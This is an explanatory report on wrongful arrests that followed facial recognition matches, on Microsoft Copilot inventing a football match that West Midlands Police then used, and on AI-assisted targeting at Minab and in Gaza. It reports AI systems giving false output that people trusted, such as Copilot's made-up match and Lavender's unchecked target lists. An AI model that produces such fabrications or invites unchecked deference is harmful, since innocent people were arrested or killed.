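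An agency can also change its plans after its auditors have closed their recommendations. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government, found that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used outside facial recognition systems and that the agency had no way to track which ones. The auditors recommended that the IRS track this use and assess its risks to privacy and accuracy. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* reports that the agency set up an approval process in December 2022, and the auditors closed the first recommendation. In May 2024 the IRS told them that it had not used such systems since then and had "no plans" to do so, and they closed the second as no longer valid. In March 2026 it bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview, a facial recognition service.

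## Wrongful arrests, false intelligence and court cases in policing

The British inspectors could not trace whether face matches had led to wrongful arrests, but lawyers and journalists have reconstructed some individual cases, mostly in the United States.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and forged identification cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that a West Fargo investigator ran the photograph on one of the fake cards through Clearview AI. The software returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed the search had also used the banks' surveillance photographs, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes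 for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

A forger can put somebody else's face on a card, so the software may have worked correctly. Even a perfect algorithm could not have identified the person using the card.

US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. By her own account she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, part of it because of unrelated probation violations. She then went to North Dakota, where she could not post $100,000 bail. Her lawyer there produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. The detectives could have looked for such records in July. Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* cites a July email notifying six of them of her arrest, nearly five months before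 the force says it knew.

The force took even longer to find its mistake about the photograph. In March 2026 it said it had used the right safeguards. Days later its chief, Dave Zibolski, learned which picture West Fargo had searched, and on 24 March he admitted errors. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His interim successor said prosecutors might file the charges again, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026).

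Lipps says she lost her rented home, her car and her dog while she was in jail. In September 2026 she sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). In its reply, the city admits that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). But it denies that Heck relied on the match alone, and argues that any fault belongs to Lipps or to others outside its control. The city has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

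### Alvi Choudhury

Police in England can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion without a judge's warrant. In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police had matched his custody photograph to footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, but he spent nearly ten hours in custody. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage had none and looked about ten years younger.

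The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021 (Eastern Eye, *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*). They took no further action but kept the picture. They have now taken another, so future searches will include two photographs of him.

Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. In a statement reproduced in Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*, the force said its officers had made their "own visual assessment" after the match. But the officers knew the software had matched him, which may have influenced their assessment. Neville, the former Metropolitan Police detective, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has about 40 officers trained to recognise faces and consulted none of them before the arrest.

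Choudhury is seeking compensation from Thames Valley Police and Hampshire's force, which made the arrest. This case alone cannot show that the algorithm's higher rate of false matches for Asian people caused the error.

### Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had linked his old driving-licence photograph to a blurred image from the shop's camera. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000.

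His settlement also changed the rules. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives the main terms:

- Detectives may not put someone in a lineup on the basis of a face match alone.
- A match and the lineup identification that follows it are not enough to seek an arrest warrant.
- Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

The city also agreed to train officers and to audit its cases back to 2017. The restriction on lineups matters because the software looks for people who resemble the offender. If it finds an innocent lookalike and detectives show his picture to a witness, the witness may pick him because of the same resemblance, so the identification would not be independent evidence against him.

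Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They had put her photograph in a lineup after a face search, and the victim of a carjacking chose her. Popular Science's *Pregnant woman arrested after facial recognition tech error* notes that the woman in the footage was visibly not pregnant. Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention, and a judge dismissed the charges within a month.

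Woodruff sued the city and the detective. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024 (Levy, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). The judge called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" (Michigan Public, 2025), but in August 2025 she ruled for the detective because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, the evidence that the US Constitution requires for an arrest. The lawyer planned to appeal. The settlement now bars Detroit's detectives from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a lineup, but it does not cover arrests by other cities' police.

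Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The decline began before the settlement, so the settlement explains only part of it. A member of the city's police board welcomed the low number, but the number of searches does not show whether detectives are solving fewer crimes.

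Detroit could afford the lawsuits. It paid another $110,000 to Michael Oliver, whom police had misidentified in 2019 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). Together, the two payments were about a sixth of the $2.4 million the police department had spent on facial recognition by 2022.

### Searches that police hid from judges

American police often need a judge's approval for an arrest warrant, but a judge cannot question a face match that the application does not mention. In 2022 a detective in Louisiana identified Randal Reid, who had never been to the state, as a thief. The detective cited "a credible source", which was Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the identification to get a second warrant, so two police agencies sought Reid's arrest because of the same undisclosed match.

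In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been at work in Nebraska on the day of the attempt. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Kilmer told the court he had found the photograph using "investigative tools".

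Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a "clearly established" right. He argued that no earlier case had found it unconstitutional to rely on facial recognition alone. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit go ahead. He wrote that trusting the software without question is not very different from trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He held that a detective may not leave the assessment of probable cause to AI, and that any reasonable officer would know this even without an earlier case.

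Kilmer can still win immunity later. At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Woodruff's case had reached a later stage, where she needed evidence. The detective in her case also had evidence besides the match, because the victim picked Woodruff from a lineup, although the match had led to that lineup.

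Hiding a facial recognition search can also endanger a prosecution. In a Cleveland murder case, police got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without disclosing that his name came from Clearview. They found a handgun, which would be strong evidence if it links him to the murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The trial judge had not decided whether the police had misled the court deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of their application would have justified the search. A brief published by NACDL (2026), an association of defence lawyers, shows that the dispute was before the courts again in April 2026.

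| Person | Time in custody | What exposed the error | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | 163 days | Bank records from her lawyer | $10 million lawsuit pending |
| Alain Osorio | 15 days | Proof that he was at work in Nebraska | Lawsuit against the detective pending |
| Randal Reid | 6 days | His lawyer pointed out differences from the man on video | Sheriff's office paid $200,000 |
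| Alvi Choudhury | Nearly 10 hours | Police inquiries after the arrest | Compensation claim |

### Why the known cases are a minimum

By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States involving facial recognition, counting one case and the 13 others mentioned in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The count reached at least 15 in June, when Robert Dillon sued over his arrest in Florida, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a different organisation, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

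The true number is probably much higher, because a case becomes known only if somebody learns that police used the software and makes it public. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police often do not tell defence lawyers or even judges when they have used it. Innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail sooner may also never be counted.

The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police make or how many arrests follow. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be one in 625 if the searches had led to 10,000 arrests, but one in 62,500 if they had led to a million.

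A published error rate can also mislead. Eurasia Review cites a trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8%. Neither figure shows how many innocent people the police arrested.

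Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest even when the match is correct. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how somebody took photographs of Nick, a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing as a child. Police used facial recognition to identify the man in the pictures and correctly matched them to Nick, so a test of the algorithm's accuracy would count the search as a success. Nick spent a night in jail and had to live apart from his children, and the case cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees.

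### The football match that never took place

False intelligence can also come from generative AI. In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. A local safety group had barred the Israeli club's supporters after West Midlands Police advised that the match was high-risk. The force's report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

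Parliament's Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the error. He told the committee the force did not use AI, and in early January 2026 he said an officer had found the match through a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct this, having just learned that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He apologised and said he had not meant to mislead anyone.

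The home secretary had asked the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, to review the force's advice. After receiving his findings on 14 January, she told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford. She could not dismiss him, because only the area's elected police and crime commissioner had that power. Guildford retired two days later.

Anyone could have checked the match against West Ham's results in a minute. But the mistake was one of several in the force's report, and Cooke mainly criticised the force for confirmation bias, meaning that it had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The group might well have barred the supporters even if Copilot had given the right answer.

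If the officer had saved the exchange with Copilot alongside the report, Guildford could have told the committee where the match came from when it first asked. Instead, the force gave the right explanation about three months after writing the report. That was still faster than most of the American lawsuits, and a senior officer lost his job over the episode. But few errors get this much attention. No chief constable resigned over Choudhury's arrest, which took place the same month.

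### What courts can make police disclose

Defendants can challenge police use of facial recognition only if they know about it. New York police ran a facial recognition search with an image from a security camera, witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs, and prosecutors in New Jersey accused him of an armed robbery. Arteaga knew about the search and asked for details of it and the software. The trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) an appeals court ordered the prosecution to hand over material that included the software's error rates, any changes to the image and the other possible matches.

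The court reasoned that the defence needed this material to test how reliable the identification was and to argue that someone else committed the robbery. The ruling applies only in New Jersey, and it came too late to help Arteaga much. He had already spent years in jail awaiting trial, and he later pleaded guilty, so no jury heard a challenge to the software.

Vendors may object that such details are trade secrets. A judge can let defence experts examine them under a confidentiality order, but this takes time and money that many defendants lack.

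Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face in public with live facial recognition cameras. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its own legal duty to check. The ruling led forces to change their rules on live facial recognition.

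Under *Bridges*, a police force that buys software and cannot find out how it performs for different groups may have to test it or stop using it. The ruling did not prohibit the technology. Bridges had not been wrongfully arrested and did not win damages.

In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in 2025. Under the rule, a machine's output offered in court without an expert witness would have to meet the standard that already applies to experts, which requires enough data and reliable methods, properly applied. Public comments closed in February 2026, and the rule is not in force. It would do little about most wrongful arrests, because prosecutors rarely show a face match to a jury and instead rely on the evidence that police gather after it. A New Jersey bill mentioned by ID Tech would limit the use of face matches in applications for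 arrest warrants, which is where the Osorio case went wrong.

### Vagle's argument about cognitive surrender

The law professor Jeffrey Vagle thinks such cases will keep happening. He argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) that AI tools produce ignorance as well as knowledge. Police can't see how the software reached its answer, and because that answer seems the best available, they have less reason to look for others. Vagle warns of "cognitive surrender", in which people accept a system's output with little scrutiny instead of using their own judgement. When the output is wrong, the agency can blame the software, which can't be held accountable. He calls this an accountability sink, and concludes that good-faith use of AI can shield police from liability.

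Fargo's defence, that its officers acted in good faith and that other agencies ran the searches, fits this description fairly well. But Vagle wrongly attributes the admission of errors to police in West Fargo, when Fargo's chief made it. West Fargo's detectives had the same software match and decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. If officers generally defer to AI tools over their own judgement, it is hard to explain why this happened in Fargo and not in West Fargo.

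He also suggests that police in such a case probably could not fix the problem because they cannot see inside the software. But Zibolski identified a major error once he learned which photograph West Fargo had searched, and he did not need to understand the algorithm to do so. Secrecy about algorithms matters more when someone wants to know how often they fail, as Arteaga did.

The Osorio ruling is evidence against Vagle's claim about good faith, because Meredith treated unquestioning trust in the software as a reason to deny immunity. The wording of the warrant applications also raises doubt about cognitive surrender. An officer who writes "a credible source" instead of "facial recognition" may know that a judge would ask for more evidence. That would be concealment, which training about automation bias would not stop.

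Woodruff's case better supports Vagle's argument. The detective in her case ran a lineup after the facial recognition match, which looks like independent police work, and won in court. An officer who adds a weak human check to a wrong match may have more legal protection than one who adds no check.

### What lawsuits achieve

Lawsuits have won money for some victims and revealed facts such as Fargo's lack of a policy. In Detroit they also changed how detectives work, but most settlements achieve less. When the Louisiana sheriff paid Reid to settle, the case ended without a judgment on whether the sheriff's detective had broken the law, so later victims cannot cite it as precedent.

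Officers rarely pay for their mistakes themselves. Detroit and the Louisiana sheriff's office paid for their detectives' mistakes, and Fargo has contacted its insurer. Lipps is also seeking punitive damages from Heck personally, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. A federal court can't order a city to pay punitive damages in a civil rights case, but a city may choose to pay them on an officer's behalf.

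To win against the city itself, a victim must show that the city's policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. A city that worries mainly about its own liability therefore has a reason to write a policy, but the policy might put its detectives at greater legal risk. Under Florence's policy, a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith cited this as a warning that Kilmer had ignored. Heck's department had no such policy, so he may find it easier to argue that he did not know better, while the city may find it harder to defend its training.

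A guilty plea usually blocks a lawsuit, because American law generally does not let people claim damages for a conviction that still stands. The vendor is also hard to hold liable. Clearview says its software only generates leads and does not identify anyone, and Lipps did not sue the company.

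## Military investigations of AI-assisted strikes

Angela Lipps could hire a lawyer, produce her bank records and sue, but the relatives of people killed in a foreign air strike can rarely do any of this. To learn what happened, they depend mostly on the military investigating itself and publishing the result. If it doesn't, they rely on journalists and outside bodies that can't see the military's records. The fullest recent example is the American missile strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

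### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, continued to list the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that listing to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

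The missiles struck during morning lessons on the first day of the war. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room. Iranian officials have given death tolls ranging from 156 to more than 175. At least 120 of the dead were children.

The most detailed account of what went wrong inside the military is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and they described a series of missed chances:

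- An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
- The government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System to do in minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken hours.
- Some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence.
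- Central Command's civilian-harm team, which might have looked for schools and homes near a target, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site.

If one listed target in 1,000 had an outdated label, a day with 1,000 strikes would include one such mistake on average. By 11 March Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the expected number of mistakes would have been five or six. Nobody outside the military knows the real share of outdated labels.

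The old civilian-harm team might not have caught the mistake either. At an hour per target, ten people would have needed 100 hours each to review 1,000 targets, so they would have had to start well before the war or review only the riskiest sites. A school beside a military base should have been one of those sites, but the officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory.

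The table separates what outsiders can check from what rests on the word of unnamed officials.

| Claim about Minab | Basis |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Video, missile fragments, the UN inquiry and leaked preliminary findings |
| The building was visibly a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images |
| The DIA still listed it as military | Unnamed officials, in several news outlets |
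| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Unnamed sources |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials from the internal investigation |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials from the internal investigation |

### Whether an AI chose the school

No published evidence shows that an AI chose the target. People had classified the building as military years before Central Command used Maven. Staff then loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials did not say whether the software had ranked it highly. The Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so planners might have picked the site without any software. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes AI-assisted target selection at Minab as documented, which goes further than the evidence.

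In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They thought the compound probably came from a target list Central Command had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and a base is neither. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite photographs and an internet search would have turned up the school.

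The two accounts agree that people made the original mistake. They differ on how much reliance on software kept it from being caught. The later account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the investigation. If those sources are right, Minab is an example of automation bias by omission.

Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which Albergotti says scans and summarises documents. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Marta Bo concluded from early press reports that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause of the error.

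A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

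Bo, however, says that platforms of this kind have functions that flag how recent the data is and prompt further checks. If Maven had these functions in February, the staff's expectation was reasonable, and someone may have failed to set them up properly. If it did not, someone should have told the staff that they still had to check dates themselves. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but it does not show that Palantir had promised one earlier. The Pentagon has not published the contract, the training material or Maven's settings on 28 February, which would settle much of this.

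The unnamed officials are credible on some points because they worked on the investigation and satellite images support part of what they described. But they chose what to reveal, and reporters could not print the documents that would let others check it. An officer may prefer to blame staffing cuts or software rather than colleagues, while a supporter of military AI may prefer to blame analysts. Several news outlets may also be relying on the same few people. Congress can use these leaks to decide which records to demand, such as the 2019 note and Maven's history of the target, but they are a poor basis for punishing anyone because the accused cannot question an unnamed witness.

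### The Pentagon's unreleased report

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. By early March a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then ordered a full investigation into the strike by his own command. The Public's Radio reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

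A separate intelligence review stopped before its final phase. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* and Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) both relay a CNN report from July. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that the military finished the first two phases within a week, establishing what the missiles had hit and what damage they had done. It reports that the third phase, which would have looked for the causes, never received authorisation. The DIA normally conducts that phase, so it would have been examining a mistake that began with its own label. It also holds many of the records that any other investigator would need.

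Officials were much less clear in public. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Cooper told Congress in May the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The satellite images show that the school and the base were separated by walls and had separate entrances. In June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." Three weeks later he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

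The officials said the full report has been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not published it by early December. By then, even the Army's inquiry into the attack on Port Shuaiba, which came a day after the school strike, had reached the press.

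Members of Congress have tried several ways to obtain the report:

- In June senators added a clause to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, as ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes. Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, reports that the clause also covered strikes on boats.
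- In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on.
- The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In mid-October negotiators were still combining the two versions.
- In November Thomas Massie, a Republican, forced a vote on impeaching Hegseth. One of his articles covered Minab and the dismantling of civilian-harm safeguards, according to the Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which stalled it, as Al-Aqidi, in *New US Congress must demand a clear strategy on Iran*, notes.

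The Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could postpone the 30-day deadline by calling the work unfinished, as it did in July and again in October. The clause would also send the report to a committee without guaranteeing that the public or the families ever see it. A fixed date for a first version of the report, finished or not, would be harder to evade.

Other strikes have received even less attention. In May, Cooper told a Senate hearing that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties in Iran apart from Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). By then, Iranian opposition media had documented 1,701 civilian deaths. On 1 September, American bombs killed five people at and around a wedding in the town of Kuhestak. Vice President JD Vance said the government would investigate,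 but Truthout found no sign that it had. Without such inquiries, the military cannot tell whether the outdated label at Minab was a rare mistake or one of many.

### The United Nations findings

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's repression of protests. On 17 September 2026, the mission published its findings on the American strikes. It had interviewed 73 people for the whole report and examined satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission's members wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. They therefore had good evidence of what hit the school but little direct evidence of what American officers knew.

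The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that strayed from the base next door. It found "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission considered the failure to verify the target reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

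The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The American officials' account does not mention this intelligence. It and an outdated label could both have contributed, but investigators would trace the label to whoever maintained the database and the intelligence to whoever supplied and checked it.

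The mission's finding of recklessness also leaves open who knew about the risk. The analyst who made the 2019 note knew that the site had changed, but is not reported to have had any part in the strike. The officers who approved it may never have seen the note. The mission attributes the knowledge to "the US", which makes sense when the accused is a state. A criminal court would need to find that a particular person knew of the risk, and command responsibility would be hard to apply unless a commander had received a warning.

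Lawyers disagree about whether such a person exists. *When Intelligence Fails*, written six months before the mission reported, saw no sign that anyone in the targeting chain knew the building was a school. It considered a war-crimes conviction unlikely and suggested dereliction of duty under American military law, which does not require intent but does require a named individual who failed in a known duty. Bo thinks gross failures to verify a target can themselves be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so obvious that the planners could hardly deny that they accepted the risk. Her argument is stronger if the planners saw recent images than if they saw only a database entry. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

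The mission also found that a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, where it counted 22 dead, was a war crime. Central Command denies launching any strike into the city that day. The White House dismissed the report as coming from a council that spouts "unserious nonsense", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither explained in its response how the school had become a target.

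The report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it later. In November an Iranian vice-president said his government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iranian state media. These cases face serious obstacles because national courts generally give foreign states immunity for their armed forces' actions, and American law also limits suits against the US government over combat. Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither country is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which could expose its own officials to prosecution.

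### Kabul in 2021 and the programme that followed

An earlier American strike hit the wrong target without any known use of AI. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

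More time does not by itself prevent a fatal misidentification. The crews in Kabul had hours to watch one car and still made one, as did the planners before Minab, who had very little time for each of more than 1,000 targets. The Air Force's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike partly on confirmation bias, since the crews read each of Ahmadi's stops as further evidence of a plot.

The Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike, and its most senior general called it "righteous". Reporters visited the house, spoke to Ahmadi's colleagues and obtained security-camera footage of his day. Central Command admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike. Records the New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit showed that military analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed children. In both Kabul and Minab, people inside the military apparently knew of a serious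 mistake long before the public received an official account.

In December 2021 Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone over the Kabul strike. The military had imposed some punishments after an American aircraft destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

| Strike | Official admission | Published findings | Discipline |
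|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 (42 dead) | Within days | Redacted report after about seven months | Administrative punishments for 16 people |
| Kabul car, 2021 (10 dead) | After 19 days | Summary after about two months | None |
| Minab school, 2026 (more than 150 dead) | No formal acceptance by early December | None by early December | None announced |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and their circumstances differed. Journalists could reach the house in Kabul within days, and the victims in Kunduz included staff of an international charity that could press its case in Washington, whereas the families in Minab live in a country at war with the United States.

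The Kabul strike led to reform, although nobody lost a job over it. Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon published in August 2022. The plan put specialists in the commands that plan strikes and created a centre to study past mistakes and train staff. The specialists mapped the civilians around a target and suggested ways to attack it with less danger to them. ProPublica describes the work of one adviser at the centre, Bryant, a former targeting specialist who thought the military was finally getting serious about reform.

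Hegseth dismantled most of the programme after taking office in 2025. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, which implies there had been as many as 200. They also described a decision to exclude the remaining staff from planning, which was another reason nobody from the programme reviewed the school. Two days after the strike, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference (The Intercept, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called for reform and accountability after the first findings leaked. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, though its own team had reportedly shrunk to one person.

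### Lavender and the Gospel

At Minab, software reportedly failed to catch a human mistake. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software itself generated targets, both people and buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the main accounts of this in 2023 and 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and on the Hebrew site Local Call.

Six officers told Abraham about Lavender, the system that scored Palestinians on their resemblance to known militants. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were linked to militant groups. It then let officers use the list with little further checking. If the same rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Two of the officers also said that the army allowed strikes on low-ranking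 militants even if it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. The army acknowledged the system on its website in 2023, saying it helped produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had also said publicly that a target-production unit using AI went from about 50 targets a year to 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. His figures do not show how many of those targets were correct.

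The army disputes the account of Lavender. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. But in a 2023 public talk, an officer from the army's signals intelligence unit had described machine-learning software that helped find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting. The talk makes a flat denial hard to accept, although it does not show how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

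Six officers described similar habits, which is stronger evidence than a single account. Their accounts can establish that some units approved targets in seconds, but not how common this was across the army or which deaths resulted. The 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as a link to a militant group. An investigator would need the sample, the scores and the threshold to test it, and the army has released none of these.

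In Israel, a military fact-finding body examines selected incidents and passes its material to the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal case. The research charity Action on Armed Violence looked at 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the army had said it was investigating or would investigate. In 46 of them, the army had closed the case without finding fault or announced no outcome. One case ended in a prison sentence, for a soldier who abused detainees. The charity relied on media reports, so it may have missed some results.

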